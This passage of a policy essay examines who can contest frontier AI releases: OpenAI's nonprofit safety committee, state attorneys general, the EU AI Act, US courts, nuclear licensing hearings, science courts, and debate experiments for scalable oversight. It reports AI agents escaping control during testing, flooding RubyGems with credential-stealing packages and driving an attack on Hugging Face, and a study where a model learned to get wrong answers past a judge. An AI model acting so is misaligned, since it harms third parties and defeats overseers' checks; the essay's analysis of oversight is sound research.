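The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, which is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, confirms that the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must also consider only OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

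The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. Its requests for more information had also delayed other models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against his claim, although outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or why.

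The coalition doubts that part-time directors can supervise a company this large, and has found no public sign that they have their own staff for the job. Most of the directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page, lists two exceptions among the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

The committee can therefore suspend a release, but the patients' association has no right to request a suspension and would not know when the committee was reviewing a model. OpenAI could change this with little effort, and without limiting the committee's discretion, by announcing the review, accepting written counter-cases and publishing short replies.

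### Attorneys general

California and Delaware could demand these commitments because OpenAI began as a charity. State attorneys general supervise charities, whose beneficiaries usually cannot sue. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general legally represents those beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies them in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the patients of a clinic in Peru as well as the patients who want a model released sooner. Under the standard in *Amchem*, no single lawyer could be loyal to all of them. But Jennings had the power to object to a transaction OpenAI badly wanted, which more loyal representatives lack.

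OpenAI had planned to remove the nonprofit from its oversight role. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI dropped the original plan, and in October 2025 both officials agreed not to object to a revised one.

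The memorandum with California also requires senior company staff to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. OpenAI's nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a change of control or of the company's mission, and he can hire experts to review those changes at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit doesn't have to give him such notice of a model release.

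Outsiders gained some influence through Bonta's office. In a letter to him in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) answered a petition against its plans. It claimed that many of the legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts", but did not address all of them in detail. The petitioners had no power to demand even this partial answer, but Bonta did, and OpenAI needed his support.

The coalition has since checked OpenAI's compliance with 20 of the commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three "potentially noncompliant", including the rule that directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety. The coalition's evidence on that rule is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that they did not need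 to stop it. This suggests poor judgement, but it does not show that any director put profit first. The coalition cannot demand the documents that might settle the question. It also cannot sue to enforce the commitments, because the memorandum applies only to Bonta's office and OpenAI.

#### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little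 more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has dealt constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

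California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about the cost of one well-prepared counter-case. A different way of counting violations could produce a much larger sum. An injunction would matter more, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it trains and tests models before anyone decides on a release.

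Bonta chose to bring the case. The people at risk can only send his office information, and it doesn't have to reply or follow their priorities. California also has a financial interest in the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times, venture capital for AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued despite that interest, but a successor might not.

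### Regulators

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the clearest power over a released model. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three of the Act's articles provide ways to bring a problem to an authority's attention.

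Under the EU AI Act's *Article 85*, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement, such as a patients' association in Lyon, may complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that polices product safety. The authority must take the complaint into account. But the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, so a complaint about the underlying model may reach an authority with no power over it. Article 85 also lacks the guarantees in European data protection law that the authority will tell complainants the outcome and that they can go to court if it fails to act.

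Article 89 lets companies that build products on a model complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models. A firm that sells hospital software built on the model could complain, but the patients could not. Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. The panel could become a capable public opponent, but it would not have to act on a letter from patients, and the Commission would not have to act on the panel's alert. The developer has procedural rights when the Commission takes action against it.

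These powers may also come too late. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that it is uncertain whether the Act covers models in development or internal use. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI says it never intended to release. People also can't complain about an incident unless they know about it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but did not report an earlier incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

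#### American statutes, bills and promises

California's SB 53 lets members of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that three of the law's four categories of incident require physical harm to have already occurred, and the state publishes only a yearly aggregate. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

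New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act leaves enforcement to the state and doesn't let individuals sue. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped the ban, so objectors lost a legal standard they could have held a developer to.

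OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common elements of the Californian and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315, including safety evaluations, published reports and yearly independent audits, and then override state law on the same risks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that these audits would test whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether its report is complete. Under OpenAI's plan, a federal agency would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed a deadline. Anthropic has proposed that the government be able to block or reverse a release that fails its tests. In both plans, government evaluators rather than the people at risk start the process.

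Other measures concern the professionals who check AI companies. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have created a register of AI auditors and let anyone report an auditor's misconduct. A patient could have complained about an auditor, but not about the release of a model. California's SB 813, like the federal FRONTIER Act bill, provides for independent verification organisations. A verifier could choose to consider a patient's objection, but its job is to apply agreed criteria.

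The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and outsiders cannot enforce it, so CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* accurately describes it as a "statement of principles."

### Courts and the problem of future harm

An American court can suspend a decision and normally explains its rulings, which the losing side can appeal. But getting a case heard is difficult. In federal court, a plaintiff has standing only if she has suffered or will imminently suffer a concrete injury, the defendant caused it, and the court can probably remedy it.

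*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how strict this is. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report said that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit agency, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses during the period at issue, and the Supreme Court held that only these people could claim damages for the alerts. The other 6,332 could not claim damages for the risk that TransUnion might one day send their alerts to a business.

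The Court did accept that a person at risk can ask for an injunction if the harm is imminent and substantial enough. The patients would want such an injunction, but they would have to show that an attacker will probably get the model, defeat its safeguards, choose their hospital and injure them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court refused to base standing on a similar chain of guesses about government surveillance.

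An association can try to pool its members' risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide. Each person's added risk of skin cancer was about one in 200,000, but the court expected two to four cases among the group's nearly 500,000 members. At a risk of one in a million, the expected number would be half a case. The Supreme Court made pooling harder in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), when it refused to accept a statistical likelihood of harm to some unnamed member as grounds to sue.

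State courts can be more open to private suits than federal courts, but California also limits them. A private person can sue under the state's unfair competition law only if she has lost money or property, and over a public nuisance only if it injures her in a special way. Bonta doesn't have to meet either condition, so he could sue before any patient was harmed.

After an attack, the injured hospital can sue, then demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which few outside evaluators can do. Kolter's account of the two delays became public only because of a lawsuit. But the model may be obsolete by the time of trial, and the developer will argue that the attacker caused the harm, or that the hospital neglected its own security. At least eight states had sued OpenAI by November 2026 over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Associated Press. Those suits concern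 people who used the product themselves, so linking the harm to the company should be easier than in a hospital's case.

### Nuclear licensing hearings

Unlike the patients, people who live near a proposed nuclear reactor in the United States have a right to a hearing. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to offer one to anyone whose interest a licence may affect.

Under the commission's longstanding rules, opponents have 60 days after the official notice to ask for a hearing. People who live within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor generally have standing without proving that an accident is likely. Opponents must also submit at least one "contention", a specific dispute with the application that is supported by facts or expert opinion and matters to the outcome. A contention resembles a defeater in a safety case. A board, usually of one lawyer and two technical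 experts, hears the dispute and rules in writing. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. The commission generally cannot license a new reactor until after the hearing.

Boards almost never refuse a licence outright, but in January 1984 one refused an operating licence to the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois, which local groups had opposed. The board lacked confidence in the quality control of work at the site. It approved the licence that October, after further inspections and hearings.

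Opponents need experts before the hearing starts and usually have to pay for them. The process can also take years. The owner of the Indian Point plant near New York City applied in 2007 to renew its licences, and the dispute with the state and an environmental group lasted until 2017, when the owner agreed to close the plant. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to streamline its hearings and decide on new reactors within 18 months. Even 18 months would be too long for an AI model, which a better one may replace within months.

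### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist, proposed in 1967 that a separate institution should judge the scientific facts behind political decisions. A presidential advisory task force he led developed the idea in 1976. Advocates for each side would state their factual claims and question each other before a panel of impartial scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would then publish its view of the facts and leave the policy to politicians. In an AI case, the panel could judge whether an unskilled person can use a model to disable a hospital's network, but not whether the company should release the model.

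Minnesota came close to holding a science court in the late 1970s, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line. Governor Rudy Perpich offered one on the line's effects on health and safety, but the two sides never agreed on the terms. *The Science Court on Trial in Minnesota* (Casper and Wellstone, 1978) describes how the farmers also wanted to dispute whether anyone needed the line and why it had to cross their land. A ruling on health alone could have removed their strongest public argument without addressing their other objections.

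Critics also doubted that facts could be separated so neatly from values. If a trainee with a model's help succeeds in three of 100 attempts, whether an unskilled person "can" do the task depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. Many scientists disliked courtroom tactics or feared that an official verdict would make uncertain science look settled. Kantrowitz could reply that the panel would report its uncertainty. But no law required anyone to take part or wait for a verdict, so a side that expected to lose had little reason to agree.

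The idea may suit AI better than it suited power lines, because a panel could order a new test and have the result within days. But the farmers' problem would remain, since a developer that worded the question could ask about unskilled attackers and leave out criminal gangs.

### Hearings that fit the release schedule

Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, as Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade told NPR. A nuclear-style hearing for every model would practically end frontier releases, including those that fix faults in earlier models. This is a convincing objection to a full hearing on each release, but many of the disputed questions recur, and a hearing could settle them in advance.

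One such question is where to set the thresholds. A yearly hearing could consider what makes a model critically dangerous in cybersecurity, or how many hours experts should spend attacking its safeguards. If a federal agency set these rules, American administrative law would normally require it to publish a draft, consider comments and give reasons. Opponents could challenge those reasons in court. Khan criticises OpenAI's federal plan for leaving out this process. The process would take months, but no release would have to wait for it.

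A hearing could also cover a class of models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission settles many common issues once, by general rule, and opponents normally can't reopen them in an individual case. A mistake in a general rule, however, affects every licence. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the commission's general findings on storing spent fuel, partly because it had not considered what would happen if the country never built a permanent repository. The commission issued no final reactor licences for about two years while it redid the work. A ruling on a class of AI models should therefore expire quickly, perhaps after a year.

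The class would also be better defined by ability and access than by the amount of computing used in training. It could cover, for example, models that reach OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity and that anyone can use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows why training compute is a poor measure. OpenAI's small o1-mini model would almost certainly have fallen below the limit in a vetoed Californian bill, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer than each model. They don't propose public hearings, but a yearly hearing on a developer could examine procedures that apply to all its models, such as the monitoring OpenAI was not running before the Hugging Face attack.

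Some objections would still concern a single release. A fast procedure could give opponents ten days to submit a counter-case and a neutral panel five days to decide whether it raised a serious doubt. If it did, the panel could suspend the release for up to 14 days. If this procedure had started with OpenAI's warning about Astra on 7 August, the panel would have rejected a weak objection by 22 August without delaying the release. For a serious objection, it could have suspended the release until 5 September, two days after the model was actually released.

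This timetable assumes that the opponent has the evidence on the first day. If the developer changes the safeguards late, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, the counter-case could also become out of date. The panel could restart the timetable after a major change, which would also encourage developers to finish their safeguards earlier. A company could set up such a panel voluntarily, but opponents could rely on it only if the company could not replace or overrule it when the launch was at stake.

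The table compares the main forums from the position of the patients' association.

| Forum | Can the association start or join? | Heard | Reasons | Suspension | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board committee | No | No right | No right | Committee's choice | No |
| State attorney general | It can send information or a petition | At the official's discretion | No right | Only if a court orders it | No |
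| EU complaint, Article 85 | Yes | Authority must consider it | No guarantee | Authority's choice, if it has power over the product | None in the article |
| EU expert alert, Article 90 | No, only the panel | Only through the panel | No right | Commission's choice | No |
| California's SB 53 | It can report an incident | Report only | No right | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No | No |
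| Federal suit before harm | Only with standing | If it has standing | Yes | Possible | Yes |
| Suit after harm | Only if injured or representing injured members | Yes | Yes | Too late for the original release | Yes |
| Nuclear-style licensing hearing | Yes, with standing and a valid contention | Yes | Yes | Generally, for a new reactor | Yes |
| Science court, as proposed | Only if both sides agree | On facts only | On facts only | No | No |
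| Fast release panel, as sketched above | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rules require them | Up to 14 days | Only if the rules add one |

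## Whether hearing both sides leads to better decisions

A release panel like the one sketched above would give the patients' association a hearing. It is worth the trouble only if the panel decides better than the developer would have done alone, and "better" can mean several things:

- **Fewer harmful releases.** The panel stops more models that would have caused serious harm.
- **Fewer needless delays.** It lets sound models through on time.
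- **Better-calibrated confidence.** A decider is well calibrated if, of all the models she calls 90 per cent likely to be safe, about 90 per cent turn out to be safe.
- **Greater acceptance.** The people affected consider the decision fair, and those who lose the argument live with the result.

Acceptance has to be measured separately from the other outcomes, because everyone can be satisfied with a procedure that leads to factual errors. Ian Macdonald resigned as a special advocate because he feared his presence made an unjust system look fair.

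It is hard to tell whether real release decisions were right, because when a company holds a model back, nobody learns what the model would have done. Research on consumer advocates has the same weakness, since it shows that electricity prices fell but not what the right price was. Most of the evidence therefore comes from economic models and from experiments with questions whose answers the researchers already know.

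### What the economic models assume

Many people believe that if rivals compete to persuade a judge, all the relevant evidence will come out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) worked out when this is true. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

A sophisticated decision-maker may not need an opponent. Suppose she knows that the developer had a trainee attack a practice hospital network with the model's help. If the developer doesn't report the result, she assumes it was the worst possible. The developer will then report any better result, so her assumption is correct when it reports nothing.

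A naive decider takes what she hears at face value and doesn't wonder what is missing. Competition between two parties is not generally enough to help her, because both may want to hide the same fact. But if their interests are sufficiently opposed, whenever she is about to decide wrongly, one of them has a reason to show her the fact that would change her mind.

That works only if the opponent knows the fact. A patients' association would want to tell the panel about the trainee, but it may never have heard of him. A critic who depends on the developer for access also has interests less opposed to the developer's than they appear. And real parties can slant the evidence, for instance by choosing the test that suits them. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) accounts for this by letting each party misrepresent evidence in its own favour at a cost.

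#### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why a single neutral investigator, the obvious alternative to two advocates, may not look hard enough for evidence on both sides.

Suppose a company plans to offer a model only to customers it has vetted. Evidence of danger would justify holding the model back, and evidence of safety would justify offering it to everyone. If both turn up, they cancel out and the company keeps to its plan. The company can't see how hard an investigator it has hired works, so it pays her a bonus if her evidence changes the decision. Once she has found evidence of danger, she would lose the bonus by also finding evidence of safety, so she stops looking.

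Two advocates don't have this problem. One earns a bonus if the company holds the model back, and the other earns one if it releases the model to everyone, so each has a reason to keep looking for evidence that supports her own side. But each also has a reason to hide any evidence she finds that supports the other side.

The argument assumes that both advocates have the budget to search for evidence. If only the developer's advocate does, the company hears only one side, which may well be worse than relying on a neutral investigator. The case for advocates is also weaker if the company can check an investigator's effort directly, for example by reading her test logs.

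#### Who should lose when nobody proves anything

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates for himself. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

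An invented case shows how this works. A decider starts undecided about whether a model is dangerous. If it is safe, the developer has a 90 per cent chance of being able to prove it. If it is dangerous, an outside opponent has only a 20 per cent chance of being able to prove that. In the event, neither proves anything. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is dangerous is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

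The developer's failure to prove safety is strong evidence of danger, because a developer with a safe model could usually have proved it. The opponent's failure to prove danger tells us little, since she would probably have failed even if the model were dangerous. A decider who initially thought one model in ten was dangerous should now put the probability that this one is dangerous at 47 per cent. The burden of proof therefore belongs with the better-informed side, which supports the rule from Buhl and colleagues that a system counts as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. An executive who replies that nobody has demonstrated any harm is placing the burden on the opponent, who is less able to meet it.

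Shin's comparison does not cover an opponent who knows much less than a neutral investigator would. The UK's AI Security Institute, with its own testers and access to the model, might find out more than a patients' association with only the system card could tell a panel.

#### What happens when one side runs more tests

In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) model a trade-off between the parties' better information and a neutral investigator's lack of bias. In the inquisitorial system, the investigator reports the average of what she finds. In the adversarial system, each party shows only its most favourable evidence, and the decision depends on the difference between the two sides' evidence. Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither system is always better.

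The adversarial method can work well when the parties are equal. Suppose a safety test's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so the true average is 50. Each side runs the test nine times and shows the panel only the result that best supports its case. On average, the developer will show a 90 and the opponent a 10, and a panel that averages the two will get 50, which is correct. If the developer instead runs 99 tests and the opponent runs one, they will show a 99 and a 50 on average, and the panel will get 74.5 even though neither side has lied. A panel that knew how many tests each side had run could correct for this, which is a good reason to make both sides disclose the number.

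*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, by Demougin and Deffains, also finds that limited money can weaken the case for an adversarial procedure. In their model, the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be preferable, because the state controls all the spending on investigation, whereas in an adversarial trial each party can investigate only as far as its wealth allows.

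Funding the poorer side is the natural way to reduce the imbalance, but the richer side may respond by spending more. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) analyses lawsuits as contests of this kind. If a developer answered every funded counter-case with twice as many consultants, the argument would cost more but not necessarily be better.

### One hundred proposed releases

The models don't show how good an opponent has to be. Suppose developers propose 100 releases, and ten have a serious defect that their own reviewers missed. Without an opponent, all ten go ahead.

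If 10 of 100 proposed releases are harmful, and the decider blocks a release whenever an opponent finds its defect, a weak opponent who finds 20 per cent of the defects leaves eight harmful releases. A strong opponent who finds 70 per cent leaves three. If each also objects to all 90 sound releases and 10 per cent of those objections succeed, each delays nine models unnecessarily.

| | No opponent | Weak opponent | Strong opponent |
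|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful releases | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Sound releases delayed | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Successful objections that were right | – | 2 of 11 | 7 of 16 |
| Worth having if one harmful release costs more than | – | 4.5 needless delays | 1.3 needless delays |

The last row compares the two errors. The strong opponent prevents seven harmful releases but causes nine delays, so including her does more good than harm if a harmful release is more than 9/7, or about 1.3, times as bad as a delay. For the weak opponent, the threshold is 9/2, or 4.5. Nine of the strong opponent's 16 successful objections were wrong, so an executive who looked back at her record might conclude that she was a nuisance, even though she had prevented most of the harm.

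The opponents also add $38.6 million to the cost of 100 challenges, at the $386,000 per challenge estimated earlier. If a needless delay costs $10 million, the strong opponent is worth the expense once a harmful release costs more than about $18 million, and the weak one once it costs more than about $64 million. Both figures are far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. For ordinary defects, such as a model that gives bad tax advice, the weak opponent could easily do more harm than good.

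The result depends heavily on how common defects are. If only one release in 100 had a serious defect, the strong opponent would prevent an average of 0.7 harmful releases per 100 and delay 9.9 sound ones. A harmful release would then have to do about 14 times as much harm as a delay for the challenges to be worthwhile. This supports reserving full challenges for models above a capability threshold, where defects are more likely and more harmful.

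A panel can also improve the result by getting better at rejecting bad objections, even if no one finds another defect. If the weak opponent's objections to sound releases succeeded only 2 per cent of the time, she would cause fewer than two needless delays and would be worth having even if a delay were slightly worse than a harmful release.

The developer and the public will often get different results from this calculation. Suppose a harmful release does society five times as much harm as a delay, so that both opponents are worth having. The developer bears all the harm from a delay but only a tenth of the harm from the release, because the rest falls on hospitals and patients. For the developer, a harmful release is then half as bad as a delay, so the developer would sensibly refuse to hire either opponent.

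### Human advocates in the laboratory

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran the best-known experiments on courtroom procedure and collected them in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one, participants judged an assault case in which the accused claimed self-defence. Some had first read several similar cases that led them to expect guilt. This expectation influenced them less when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person did. Similarly, an AI company's leaders have usually seen many models launch without disaster, which leads them to expect the same of the next one.

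In another experiment, law students searched for facts before a hearing. Those who represented a client with a weak case searched harder than neutral investigators did, so the evidence that reached the judge made the weaker side look stronger than it was. Whether this is a fault depends on which error does more harm. A patients' association with a poor case might search until it had a respectable one and delay a sound release, but the same diligence would turn up defects that a neutral tester had stopped looking for.

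Thibaut and Walker also studied whether people accept the procedure. Participants in a business game were accused of spying on a rival team, and a judge decided the case. Whether they won or lost, participants considered the adversarial procedure fairer and were more satisfied with it. People seem to value presenting their own case for its own sake. This satisfaction may not extend to those who receive the criticism, since the business students in the devil's advocacy experiments preferred to work by consensus.

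In a later article, *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker separated truth from fairness. They recommended adversarial procedures for conflicts of interest, where the aim is a fair division, but thought a decider who controlled the investigation could better settle a purely factual dispute. A release decision involves both questions of fact, such as whether a trainee can disable a hospital, and conflicts of interest, such as how much risk patients should bear for faster drug research.

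In experiments published in 2000, the economist Michael Block and his colleagues compared how often a hidden, decisive fact came out under an adversarial procedure and under one where a judge ran the questioning. When only the party with something to hide knew about the fact, the judge-run procedure revealed it more often. When the other party had some idea of it, the adversarial procedure did better, because that party knew what to ask.

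If the same holds for AI, an opponent who knows nothing about a developer's internal tests will improve the decision less than a neutral inspector with the right to ask questions. An opponent who had seen a list of the tests, even without the results, might do better than the inspector. Such a list would reveal few secrets, so a developer could supply it at little risk.

### AI systems that argue before a judge

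Since 2018, AI researchers have studied debate as a way to supervise future models, which they expect to know more than their supervisors. They hope that a person who can't check an answer could still judge an argument between two models about it. Most of their experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, in which one person argued for a single answer. Debates were also about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced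 the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy.

The advantage of debate returned with better models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and found that human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate between models, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. AI judges were right 76, 54 and 48 per cent of the time, respectively. The human judges' confidence was also better calibrated after a debate.

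The debaters in both experiments had read a text that the judge had not, so part of the benefit came from quoting it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered more kinds of task, including some in which the judge could see everything. Debate again did better than consultancy, but not clearly better than the judge answering unaided. The paper also describes consultancy as a weak baseline, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

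Suppose that 90 of 100 proposed releases are sound. A decision-maker who always believes the developer will be right 90 times. If she instead hears a debate, and judges both sound and defective models with the 84 per cent accuracy of Michael and colleagues' judges, she will delay about 14 sound models and release one or two defective ones, making about 16 errors instead of ten. The debate lowers her number of correct decisions, but it also stops more than eight harmful releases. That is worthwhile if a harmful release does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a needless delay.

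#### The results of 2025 and 2026

Later experiments tested subjects people already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while a single adviser lowered it slightly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about little-known technologies, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consulting a single adviser did not improve accuracy. The gain from debate is large, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.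 In the example of 100 releases, a decider with that accuracy would delay about 38 sound models to stop about six defective ones.

Of the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate, 75 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all the judges in that analysis. But only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident, so a panel that acted only when it was this confident would leave most disputes unsettled.

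The researchers also combined judges into groups. When group members voted independently and confident votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result for people in the study. Discussing the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that intense discussion helps groups, but their participants each held different evidence, whereas these judges had all read the same debate. A release panel could reasonably discuss what each member knows and then vote in secret.

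AI judges gained much less. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that could be due to chance. Three small open models also became less accurate, one of them significantly. Groups of AI judges that had to reach a consensus did worse after talking than before. A company that let a model decide which objections deserved an answer could end up making worse decisions than it would have made without the debate.

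*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why results differ so much, though it tested only five combinations of models, too few to prove a rule. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three combinations, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as one more opinion to summarise.

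Where criticism did help, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. For release decisions, that would mean approving fewer harmful models with almost no increase in needless delays. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique. If this holds for safety cases, a panel with five days to decide could rely on one written counter-case and its own checks instead of several rounds of argument.

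Other results are clearly negative. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. They found that manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

### When one debater is more skilled

In most of these experiments, the two debaters are copies of the same model or people from the same pool, so they are much more alike than a developer and a patients' association.

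Khan and colleagues found that judges reached the truth more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when a lone adviser was more persuasive. Their explanation is that a model argues more convincingly for a correct answer than for an incorrect one, and that this gap widens as the model improves. However, their result for debate comes from matches in which both sides improved together.

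They rated debaters with the Elo system used in chess, where the chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 depends on the difference between their ratings:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Suppose, for illustration, that having the correct answer is worth 100 Elo points. If the debaters are equally skilled, the one with the correct answer wins 64 per cent of the time. If the debater with the wrong answer is 200 points more skilled, the correct one wins 36 per cent of the time, and the judge is right less often than by tossing a coin. Raising both debaters' skill by the same amount would not help unless the advantage of being right also grew.

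Michael and colleagues found that in 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. A more skilled debater would have avoided many of these oversights, as a lawyer probably would have for Helen Steel and David Morris in the McDonald's trial.

Critics can also be too persuasive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, the trained model learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy by about two percentage points. But in early trials the critic learned to write longer and longer texts, which the judge favoured, and it soon won almost every time, even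 though many of the solutions were correct. The researchers stopped this by limiting the critic to 150 words, which they admitted left it less room to explain a subtle flaw.

A critic of that kind would cause needless delays in a release panel's decisions. The opposite problem is more likely, with a developer submitting a safety case of several hundred pages to a panel that has five days to read it. An equal word limit for both sides' main arguments, with the evidence in appendices, would reduce either side's advantage.

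### AI advocates for people who cannot pay

Seven person-months of expert work cost far more than most patients' associations could raise. A language model could read a safety case in minutes, list its unstated assumptions, draft defeaters and explain them in plain English to the hospital's technicians. People would still have to check the draft and run any new tests, but the analysis might take much less than the estimated four person-months.

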